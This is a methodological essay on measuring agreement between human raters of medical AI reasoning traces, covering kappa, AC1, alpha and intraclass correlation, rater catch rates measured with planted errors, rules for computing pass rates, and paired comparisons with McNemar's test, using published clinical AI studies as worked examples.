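The two raters agree on 170 of the 200 traces, so raw agreement is 85%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each rater passed a random 90% of the traces without reading them, both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

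Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' pass rates, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance agreement:

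AC1 = (p_o − p_g) / (1 − p_g), with p_g = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two pass rates. With π at 0.90, chance agreement is only 0.18, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.82.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the traces. It can handle missing judgments, graded scores and any number of raters. For the 200 traces, alpha is 0.17, the same as kappa.

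Researchers who collect numerical scores often use the intraclass correlation instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the traces, as opposed to differences between raters or random error. Some versions count it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, and some don't. A paper can also report the correlation for a single rater or for the average of the whole panel, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. If the single-rater value is R, the value for the average of *k* raters is

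R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Averaging five raters' scores raises the correlation from 0.40 for a single rater to 0.77, although the individual raters are no better at judging traces.

### When most traces pass

Kappa and AC1 differ so much in the example because nearly all the verdicts are passes. Kappa treats every verdict as a possible guess, so two raters who both pass 90% would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance, which leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement above chance. The raters in the example agreed on 85%, three points above chance. If each had passed 50% and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.70.

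Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some traces, and guess less when almost all verdicts are the same. As the pass rate approaches 100%, chance agreement falls towards zero in AC1 but rises towards 100% in kappa.

Neither assumption is always right. If two raters each failed a random 10% of traces without reading them, their kappa would correctly be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.78. A reader who saw only the AC1 might think they were careful judges. But kappa can also be low for good raters if the sample contains too few flawed traces to show their ability.

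The table of counts is more informative than either statistic. In the example, when one rater passed a trace, the other also passed it in 165 of 180 cases (92%), but when one rater failed a trace, the other agreed in only 5 of 20 (25%). The raters mostly disagreed about which traces were flawed, and a developer needs that information most.

A study with two raters should therefore report all four counts, as well as kappa and AC1. With a larger panel, it can report how many traces received each number of passes, along with each rater's own pass rate and alpha for the panel. Each statistic needs a confidence interval and its full name, which for an intraclass correlation includes whether it is for one rater or an average. *IPF-RAG*, which evaluated AI treatment plans for a lung disease, is a useful example of how to report graded scores. Most of its scores were between 3 and 5 out of 5, so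 its comparison of an AI judge with physicians includes the rates of exact and near agreement as well as AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for close scores.

If two raters each passed traces at random at CARE's rate of 82.14%, they would agree on about 71% of them. Du and colleagues did not report raw agreement, but even 80% would give a kappa of only 0.32.

### Why published results differ so widely

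Published agreement between raters ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. In *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026), five physiotherapy lecturers scored three AI models' reasoning about low-back pain on scales from 0 to 10. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored six models' reasoning about 30 patients, once in English and once in Polish. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists rated how well four models' treatment recommendations for 151 patients matched the decisions of a hospital's specialists.

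| Study | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Knauer and colleagues | 5 | Intraclass correlation for the average of five raters: 0.12 overall, 0.00 for conceptual reasoning |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | 2 | Intraclass correlation for a single rater: 0.97 |
| Babic and colleagues | 4 | AC2: 0.70; alpha: 0.63 |

Agreement in the physiotherapy study is even weaker than the correlation of 0.12 suggests, because that figure is for the average of five raters and corresponds to about 0.03 for one rater. The lecturers had more than five years of experience and were all treating patients, so a lack of qualifications probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

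A more likely explanation is that the responses were too similar. The median scores for all three models were 8 or 9 on every quality and task. Suppose the variance due to random error is 1. If the variance between responses is 4, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If the variance between responses is only 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though the raters are just as precise. The physicians in the bilingual study rated much more varied responses. GPT-5 averaged about 19 out of 24 points in both languages, while the Polish model Bielik averaged about 11.

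*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect because the same three experts judged different kinds of material. Each had more than 15 years of experience, and they practised together before they began. The intraclass correlation for their average correctness score was 0.435 on answers to standard questions about recovery after childbirth and 0.895 on answers to real patients' questions. On the standard questions, one model's final correctness scores were all 4 out of 5, and the other's averaged 3.88. On the patients' questions, the averages were 4.75 and 3.35. The comparison is imperfect because the experts scored the patients' questions in sets of three, which may have evened out small differences of opinion.

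Whether raters have an answer key also matters. For each patient in the bilingual study, the physicians had a list of plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the tests needed to confirm it. They could award a point when a diagnosis was on the list. The physiotherapists instead used their professional judgement for most qualities. Their most detailed instructions were for conceptual reasoning, which covers skills such as forming a hypothesis and justifying a test, yet their agreement on it was 0.00. General descriptions of good reasoning may not be enough when experts differ about the right treatment, as Knauer and colleagues think they do for low-back pain. This effect is hard to separate from that of the narrow range of scores. It would help to know how often two physiotherapists scored within one point of each other, because that rate doesn't depend on how much the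 responses vary.

The 0.00 is also harder to interpret because 20% of the scores for conceptual reasoning were missing in each of the three tasks. This would happen if one of the five raters had skipped the question throughout.

The melanoma result falls between the other two. The oncologists could compare each recommendation with the actual treatment decision, which was surgery alone for about two thirds of the patients, but they had to judge for themselves how closely the two matched. Between 79% and 94% of their ratings were favourable, depending on the model, so it is not surprising that AC2 was higher than alpha.

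Raters whose scores correlate highly can also disagree on individual cases. The two physicians in the bilingual study gave different total scores to 125 of the 360 responses, or 35%. Most of these scores differed by one or two points, but 18 responses had scores that differed by three to eight points and went to a third physician. If researchers turned the totals into passes and fails, the two physicians' verdicts would differ on any response whose scores fell on either side of the cut-off.

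### Disagreement over acceptable answers

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* is the research behind an October 2026 report that clinicians disagreed on whether AI health advice was acceptable. Fifteen clinicians and clinical researchers, split by expertise, used a new rubric to judge 250 items. These were 200 AI outputs, including letters between doctors and health videos, and 50 replies from Reddit users whose profiles identified them as physicians. For ten qualities, such as accuracy and safety, the raters chose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree", "strongly agree" and "not applicable".

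Pairs of raters gave exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of material. When the researchers merged the two kinds of "agree" and the two kinds of "disagree", agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so many of the differences were about how good or bad an output was. Some of the rise is automatic, because fewer categories leave raters fewer ways to differ. Even then, pairs gave conflicting responses in about a fifth to two fifths of comparisons, including cases where only one rater thought the question applied.

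Agreement between raters (AC2) ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. All the raters were investigators on the study that developed the rubric, so clinicians new to it might agree less.

### When two panels rank systems differently

The size of a disagreement matters less than whether it changes the comparison between systems. Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* with DeepMedix-R1, a new system much like CARE. Four chest X-ray physicians worked in two pairs, and each pair judged the reasoning of DeepMedix-R1 and a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the same 210 cases.

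| Quality and system | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, DeepMedix-R1 | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Correct steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| Complete traces, DeepMedix-R1 | 76.5% | 95.4% |
| Complete traces, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 92.4% |

The first pair found Qwen's steps more often correct, by about six percentage points, and the second pair found the opposite by about the same margin. Both pairs rated DeepMedix-R1 as more complete, one by 14 points and the other by three. Zhu and colleagues describe agreement between the pairs as relatively high, at 0.77 for correctness and 0.74 for completeness. Even with that agreement, the pairs reached opposite results on a difference of about six points, so CARE's gap of 8.2 points may not be reliable either. Each pair preferred DeepMedix-R1 overall in about three quarters of cases.

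### Impossible kappas

Agreement statistics are easy to miscalculate. Kappa cannot fall below −1, but Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026) report much lower values in *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, in which eight plastic surgeons judged three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The kappas were −73.428 for which answer was easiest to understand, −22.342 for which one belonged in a brochure, and −6.125 for which one was problematic.

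Kappa cannot fall below −1. It is lowest when the raters never agree, with one passing exactly the traces the other fails. Chance agreement is then at most 0.5, so kappa is at least (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. Cohen's kappa also compares only two raters, so a panel of eight needs an average over pairs or another statistic, such as alpha. The software may have produced an intraclass correlation instead, since some versions of that statistic have no lower limit.

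Tabrisi and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.963 for accuracy and conclude that the surgeons consistently agreed on what was accurate. Other kappas in the same analysis are impossible, so this one isn't reliable either, although it looks plausible by itself. Readers could check it if the study published the individual ratings.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement sets a minimum on how often raters are wrong. If two raters disagree on 15% of traces, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%. High agreement doesn't rule out a high error rate, because raters who all lack the same piece of medical knowledge can reach the same wrong verdict.

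Two other quantities describe a rater's accuracy. The acceptance rate, *a*, is the probability that the rater passes a sound trace, and the catch rate, *c*, is the probability that the rater fails a flawed one. A rater who passes everything has an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of 0%.

Agreement can change a great deal while both of these stay the same. Consider two raters who each accept 95% of sound traces and catch 60% of flawed ones, and who make their mistakes independently:

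| Share of traces with a flaw | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.20 | 0.87 |

When flawed traces become rare, kappa falls and AC1 rises, even though the raters' accuracy hasn't changed. Neither statistic can therefore substitute for the acceptance rate or the catch rate.

### What rater errors do to a pass rate

A pass rate mixes sound traces that raters rightly accepted with flawed traces that they missed. If *s* is the share of traces that are sound, then

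observed pass rate = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − c).

The first term is the sound traces that pass. The second is the flawed traces that pass because the rater doesn't catch the flaw. Calling the observed pass rate *q* and solving for *s* gives

s = (q − (1 − c)) / (a + c − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose CARE's raters accepted 95% of sound traces and caught 60% of flawed ones, passing the other 40%. The share of sound traces would then be (0.821 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 77%, with GPT-5 as coordinator and (0.739 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 62%, with GPT-4o. Both shares are lower than the published pass rates, but the gap between them is 15 percentage points instead of 8.2. When raters have the same error rates on both systems, the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

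The estimates depend heavily on the catch rate, which nobody has measured for this panel. The next table keeps the acceptance rate at 95%:

| Catch rate | Sound traces, GPT-5 | Sound traces, GPT-4o | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 78% | 9 |
| 80% | 83% | 72% | 11 |
| 60% | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| 40% | 63% | 40% | 23 |

A pass rate of 82% could therefore mean that about one trace in seven is flawed, or that more than one in three is. Like the pass rates, these figures apply only to traces that reached correct answers.

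The formula fails if *a* + *c* equals 1, because a rater then passes sound and flawed traces equally often and the verdicts contain no information about soundness. The formula can also give an impossible share, below 0% or above 100%, when the assumed rates don't fit the data. For example, if the acceptance rate is 95%, a panel with a catch rate of 10% should pass at least 90% of traces. CARE's pass rate is lower, so those two rates can't both be right for it.

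The calculations so far assume that raters catch errors equally well in both versions. If they don't, the published gap could appear without any difference in reasoning. Suppose 60% of the traces are sound in both versions and raters accept 95% of those. Out of 100 traces, 57 sound ones pass and 40 are flawed. If raters catch 37% of the flawed traces in the GPT-5 version, about 25 of them also pass, which gives the published pass rate of 82%. If they catch 58% in the GPT-4o version, about 17 pass, which gives the published 74%.

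This could happen if GPT-5's errors were harder to notice because it wrote more fluently or sounded more certain. The concern is reasonable because the *CLExEval* traces could be fluent and wrong. There is no direct evidence that it happened in CARE's evaluation, but the two pass rates can't rule it out. Better agreement between raters couldn't either, because persuasive wording could mislead all of them in the same way.

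### Evidence that clinicians miss AI errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six cases.

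*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a test of electrical activity in the muscles, although the physicians had never received a result from such a test.

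Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

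These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted 11.6-point difference would come entirely from the other three cases, where it would be about 23 points. The effect on people who read the flawed advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

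In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) reported a larger trial with images, in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. It rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations. When the predictions came from a systematically biased model, it fell to 11.3 points below the 73% baseline.

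Explanations did little to help clinicians against the biased model. They showed which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, so a clinician could in principle have noticed when it had used the wrong ones. CARE's outlined regions could help raters notice similar errors, but this trial is a reason not to assume that they will.

Experience reduces the errors that wrong suggestions cause, but does not eliminate them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

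None of these experiments measured a rater's catch rate. The participants were trying to diagnose patients with the AI's advice. A rater only has to judge the AI's text, often with more time, and a paid rater told to look for errors would probably find more of them. But the errors in a study like CARE's may also be harder to find. A wrong diagnosis conflicts with the patient's symptoms, whereas a flawed step that leads to the right answer may not conflict with anything the rater has noticed. The trials therefore make a perfect catch rate implausible, but they don't show whether the formula should use 40%, 60% or 80%.

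The order in which raters see the material may also matter, because a rater who opens a trace sees the AI's interpretation straight away. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that even physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. They deferred particularly strongly when they also saw its explanation first. Researchers could ask raters to record what they see in the image before reading the trace, but the evidence for this remedy is mixed. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

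### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Researchers can measure the catch rate by giving raters traces with errors that the researchers put there, as Qazi and colleagues did with diagnostic advice. The qualifying test described earlier uses the same idea to select raters. Here the planted errors go into the main study, where they show how well the chosen raters perform under its actual conditions:

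1. Specialists with plenty of time choose traces that they agree are sound, from both systems.
2. The researchers copy some of these and put one error into each copy. They might change "left" to "right", add an enlarged heart that isn't in the image, cite a test that nobody performed, or delete a step that rules out another diagnosis. The edited text should match the original in style and be about as long.
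3. They mix the altered traces and the verified sound ones with the ordinary traces. No rater sees both versions of the same trace, since the comparison would reveal the change.
4. The share of altered traces that raters fail is the catch rate, and the share of verified sound traces that they pass is the acceptance rate.

If raters fail 24 of 40 altered traces and pass 38 of 40 sound ones, the catch rate is 60% and the acceptance rate is 95%, as in the example above. Researchers must exclude these 80 planted traces from the reported pass rate. At four minutes per trace, reading them all would add more than five hours to a rater's work, so researchers will usually have to divide them among the panel.

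Raters should also mark the step they think is wrong. Otherwise, a rater who fails a trace for awkward wording would get credit for catching an error in the anatomy. The researchers should calculate the catch rate separately for each system, using the same kinds of error for both. Separate rates are the only part of the procedure that could detect the problem in the last CARE example, where raters missed more of GPT-5's errors.

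The catch rate will also be uncertain. Raters who fail 24 of 40 altered traces could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 45% to 73%. If they accept 95% of sound traces, the estimated share of sound traces for CARE with GPT-5 would be 68% at the lower catch rate and 81% at the higher one. That range is still much narrower than the formula allows when nobody has measured the catch rate.

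A bigger concern is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. A swap of left and right, for example, is easy to plant and fairly easy to notice. A model's own mistakes may be subtler and fit better with the rest of its reasoning, so a catch rate from planted errors could be too high. Researchers can base the planted errors on ones they have found in the system's other traces and report the catch rate for each type. They can also have specialists examine a random sample of the ordinary traces at length, then count how many of the flaws the specialists found were also caught by the panel. The specialists will miss some flaws too, but this tests the panel on errors that the system made itself.

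Raters who know about the planted errors may become unusually suspicious, which would raise the catch rate and lower the acceptance rate. Researchers can tell them in the consent form that some traces may contain deliberate changes, without saying how many, and explain the details afterwards. If only a small share of the traces are altered, raters also have less reason to expect an error in each one.

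## Computing a pass rate and comparing it with a baseline

When the raters have finished, the researchers have a table of verdicts and need to turn it into one percentage. They can do this in at least five ways. In this invented example, three raters judged five traces, and two of the raters skipped some:

| Trace | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
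| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | pass | fail | skipped | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | pass | skipped | skipped | 1 of 1 |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 3 |
| Passes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 12 |

Each rule gives a different pass rate:

| Rule | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all judgments | 7/12 | 58% |
| Average over raters | (4/5 + 2/4 + 1/3) / 3 | 54% |
| Average over traces | (3/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/1 + 0/3) / 5 | 63% |
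| Majority vote | Traces 1, 2 and 4 pass: 3/5 | 60% |
| Unanimity | Traces 1 and 4 pass: 2/5 | 40% |

If every rater had judged every trace, the first three rules would have given the same result, because each judgment would have had the same weight. Because raters skipped some traces, pooling gives the most weight to rater 1, who judged the most traces and was the most lenient. Averaging over raters weights them all equally, including rater 3, who judged only three traces. Averaging over traces suits a claim about the share of a system's traces that are acceptable, but it gives the single verdict on trace 4 as much weight as the three verdicts on trace 1 combined.

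The two voting rules also require decisions about ties and traces with only one verdict. Trace 3 has one pass and one fail, and the table counts that tie as a failure. If ties passed, the majority rate would be 80%. Trace 4 passes under both rules because its only rater passed it. If the researchers required at least two verdicts per trace, they would drop Trace 4, and the rates would fall to 50% for majority and 25% for unanimity.

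The voting rule also changes how many errors the panel catches. Suppose three raters each accept 95% of sound traces and catch 60% of flawed ones, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote accepts 99% of sound traces and catches 65% of flawed ones. Requiring all three to accept a trace lowers the share of sound traces accepted to 86% but catches 94% of flawed ones, because a flawed trace passes only if all three miss the flaw. Real raters often miss the same flaws, so the gain from requiring unanimity would be smaller.

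Majority voting suits studies that need one reference verdict per item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used the majority verdict of three senior physicians to check an automatic grader. Unanimity makes more sense when accepting a flawed trace would be harmful. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared the two rules for a panel of AI judges, using 50 responses that clinicians had also judged. A majority rule that counted two-two ties as passes did not bring the panel closer to the clinicians' verdicts. Unanimity looked better, but the sample was too small to show which rule was more accurate.

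### How the rule changes a comparison

The choice of rule would matter less if it raised or lowered both systems' pass rates by the same amount. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, provides a case where it did not. Stinard, an emergency physician, built a system that answers questions from a patient's hospital record. The baseline was the same language model without the record. Stinard and two outside physicians judged both systems' answers to 50 questions without knowing which system had written them. They judged answers instead of reasoning traces, but the arithmetic is the same:

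| Rule | Baseline | New system | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard alone | 28% | 64% | 36 |
| Senior outside physician alone | 24% | 54% | 30 |
| Outside resident alone | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| Majority of all three | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| Both outside physicians pass it | 24% | 46% | 22 |
| Either outside physician passes it | 64% | 74% | 10 |

The new system leads under every rule, but its lead ranges from 2 to 36 points. Much of the variation comes from the resident, who seldom used the option "partially correct" and marked many borderline answers as correct. These figures count only fully correct answers as passes. If partially correct answers also passed, the lead under the majority rule would halve to 12 points.

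Stinard originally planned a different main result, based on automatic scoring of many more questions. Agreement between the two outside physicians became the main result only after reviewers objected to Stinard's many roles in the study. The verdicts did not change, and the paper reports the switch openly. But a reader who saw only the final 22-point gap would not know that the same verdicts also supported a gap of 10 points.

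### CARE's missing counts

Du and colleagues do not give the counts behind CARE's pass rates of 82.14% and 73.94%, and a complete table of nine raters and 35 cases cannot produce either figure under any of the five rules. If each case had one final verdict, 28 passes would give 80.00% and 29 would give 82.86%. If each rater's judgment counted separately, there would be 315 judgments, and the closest possible rates would be 82.22% (259 passes) and 73.97% (233 passes).

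The smallest totals that produce the reported pass rates are 28 judgments for GPT-5 (23 passes) and 142 for GPT-4o (105 passes). No single total up to 315 produces both rates. If the rates are simple shares of 315 judgments or fewer, the raters must have given different numbers of judgments on the two versions.

There are several possible explanations:

- Raters skipped some cases. For example, 253 passes out of 308 and 227 out of 307 would fit, with seven and eight judgments missing.
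- The researchers averaged over raters who had judged different numbers of cases.
- They averaged the pass rates of the four test sets, as they did for accuracy.
- They used a different sample of cases for each version.
- One or both figures contain a rounding or copying error.

The published information does not favour any of these. The difference matters because 23 out of 28 and 253 out of 308 are the same percentage, but the second is based on eleven times as many judgments.

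A few published counts let readers calculate the pass rate under whichever rule they prefer. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), one reviewer accepted 74 of 120 outputs (61.7%), the other accepted 81 (67.5%), and both accepted the same 71 (59.2%). These counts give a pooled rate of 64.6% and a rate of 70% for outputs accepted by at least one reviewer.

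Researchers should also account for items they left out. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) began with 500 items. The experts agreed on 326, an adjudicator settled 143, and the researchers excluded 31 because of abstentions, which left 469. If a system passed 375 of those, its pass rate would be 80%. A reader who knew about the 31 excluded items could work out that the rate for all 500 must be between 75% and 81%.

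### What a baseline isolates

A gap between two pass rates can come from anything that differs between the two systems. CARE and its baseline differ only in the coordinator, so if the cases and raters were comparable, the 8.2-point gap measures the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the coordinator.

The gap between the two versions does not test the paper's main idea, that a system reasons better when specialized models first find and outline the relevant parts of the image, because both versions do that. It also does not show that a coordinator improves the traces. GPT-4o lowered CARE's accuracy to below that of the version with no coordinator, and it may have made the traces worse too. If raters would have accepted 80% of the traces from a version with no coordinator, most of the gap would come from GPT-4o making the traces worse, and GPT-5 would have added only about two points.

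A weak baseline can make a new system look much better than it is. When Stinard scored 400 answers with a keyword-matching program, the new system led the model without the patient's record by 38.5 percentage points, but led a version with ordinary search over the patient's notes by only 9.5. About three quarters of the larger gap came from having access to the notes. Stinard treats the keyword scores as a way to reproduce the results and does not claim that they measure clinical correctness.

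Du and colleagues ran more informative comparisons for accuracy. InternVL3-8B is the general-purpose model from which they trained CARE's answering model:

| System | Average accuracy on the four test sets |
|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B as released | 65.3% |
| InternVL3-8B trained on the same data as CARE | 70.8% |
| CARE without a coordinator | 74.9% |
| CARE with GPT-5 as coordinator | 77.5% |

CARE with GPT-5 scores 12.2 points higher than the released InternVL3-8B, but 5.5 of those points come from additional training that a single model can also receive. The trained InternVL3-8B is therefore the fairer baseline for CARE's design, and CARE without a coordinator scores about four points higher than that baseline. These figures are not direct evidence of trace quality, because the raters did not judge traces from either version of InternVL3-8B or from CARE without a coordinator.

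Three further baselines would help to show whether CARE's design improves its reasoning:

| Baseline for the traces | What a gap would measure |
|---|---|
| CARE without the outlined regions | The effect of the visual evidence |
| One model that answers alone | The combined effect of the visual evidence, the specialized models and the coordinator |
| Clinicians who explain their own answers | The distance between CARE and human reasoning |

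For the baseline without regions, the researchers would remove the crops and masks but keep the answering model and the coordinator. Du and colleagues tested the effect of visual evidence only on accuracy. Raters would still need to judge the traces, because accuracy can rise while grounding gets worse, as in the research Cohere Labs describes.

A comparison with one model alone, whether GPT-5 or the trained InternVL3-8B, is harder to make fair. The single model's trace would have no proposed names, outlines or review, so a strict rater might pass it more often because it has fewer places for an error. Raters would also recognize it immediately. The researchers could reduce both problems by showing only the written reasoning from each system and asking about the outlines separately.

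A baseline of clinicians' explanations would help readers interpret CARE's pass rate. If the same raters accepted 85% of explanations by experienced radiologists, CARE's 82% would be close to the human level. If they accepted 98%, they would have rejected CARE's traces about nine times as often as the radiologists' explanations. The clinicians would need to answer the same questions in a similar format and length, since raters could easily distinguish a radiologist's usual one-line explanation from a model's. The comparison should include only cases that both CARE and the clinician answered correctly.

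### Judging both systems on the same cases

In a paired design, the same raters judge both systems on the same cases. A difficult case or a strict rater affects both pass rates, so much of that effect cancels out in the comparison.

Stinard's figures show how a comparison without pairing can misrepresent the difference between two systems. If the lenient resident had judged only the baseline and the senior outside physician only the new system, the new system would have scored 10 points lower than the baseline (54% against 64%). If they had swapped, it would have scored 42 points higher (66% against 24%).

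Pairing also allows a more suitable statistical test. The table below sorts Stinard's 50 questions by whether both outside physicians passed each system's answer:

| | New system passes | New system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 8 | 4 |
| Baseline fails | 15 | 23 |

The systems had the same result on 31 questions, which give no information about which one is better. They differed on 19, and the new system won 15 of those. McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the systems were equally good, in which case each of the 19 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The usual formula is

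χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only one system passed. Here χ² is (15 − 4)² / 19, or 6.4. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.012, meaning that equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.2% of the time.

The formula is an approximation, so researchers with few cases often calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The chance that 19 tosses split 15 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.019, the figure Stinard reports. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious and recommend a version called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For Stinard's data, the mid-p value is 0.019 − 0.007 = 0.012.

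Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. They used the common rule that a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference. The exact test gave a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average, well below the permitted 5%, so it also misses more real differences than necessary. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The approximate formula averaged 4.3% but went slightly over 5% in 29% of the scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

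Two pass rates are not enough to carry out the test. In each of these invented results for 100 cases, the new system passes 82 and the baseline passes 74, close to CARE's rates:

| Both pass | Only the new system passes | Only the baseline passes | Both fail | p-value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 0.01 |
| 68 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 56 | 26 | 18 | 0 | 0.23 |

In the top row, the new system almost never does worse than the baseline. In the bottom row, the two systems differ on 44 cases and the baseline wins many of them, so the same eight-point lead could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell which row CARE resembles unless Du and colleagues publish all four counts and confirm that both versions were tested on the same cases.

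McNemar's test needs one verdict per system for each case, so a study with nine raters can use the majority verdict on each trace. Entering each rater's pair of verdicts separately would overstate the evidence, because raters tend to agree about the same case.

Some studies publish these counts for final answers. *MedGuideX* reports that on 897 diagnostic cases, its larger model correctly answered 133 that the model it was built from got wrong, and missed 55 that the original got right. Combined with the two accuracies, these counts give 238 cases that both models answered correctly and 471 that neither did. The value of χ² is 32.4, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

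### Preferences and ties

Raters can also look at two traces together and choose the better one. This makes small differences easier to notice, but it does not produce a pass rate, because a rater can prefer one of two bad traces or have to choose between two good ones.

The two physicians in the *MedGuideX* study compared the new model with GPT-5 in this way. Ten of the 20 cases that each of them judged were the same, so there were 40 judgments on 30 cases for each quality. They could choose either response or "same". The published win rate leaves out the ties:

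win rate = wins / (wins + losses).

The study also publishes the counts, so readers can see what happens when the ties stay in:

| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5 better | Same | Win rate without ties | Share of all judgments won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Validity | 23 | 6 | 11 | 79.3% | 57.5% |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 | 51.5% | 42.5% |
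| All four together | 93 | 28 | 39 | 76.9% | 58.1% |

"Faithfulness" here means grounding in the evidence of the case, not whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

The physicians saw no difference in faithfulness in half of the judgments, so the 85% does not mean they nearly always found MedGuideX better grounded. The result for completeness is much more solid, because there was only one tie.

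Leaving out ties also changes whether MedGuideX scores higher on faithfulness or validity. Without ties, it scores 85.0% on faithfulness and 79.3% on validity. If each tie counts as half a win, it scores 67.5% on faithfulness and 71.3% on validity.

The researchers say that leaving out ties is standard because ties carry no signal about relative quality. This is reasonable when the aim is to test which model is better, and McNemar's test ignores ties for the same reason. If the 20 untied judgments had been independent, the 17-to-3 split would have been strong evidence for MedGuideX. But a reader who wants to know how often the new model is noticeably better needs the ties, since a tie suggests that the two responses were about equally good.

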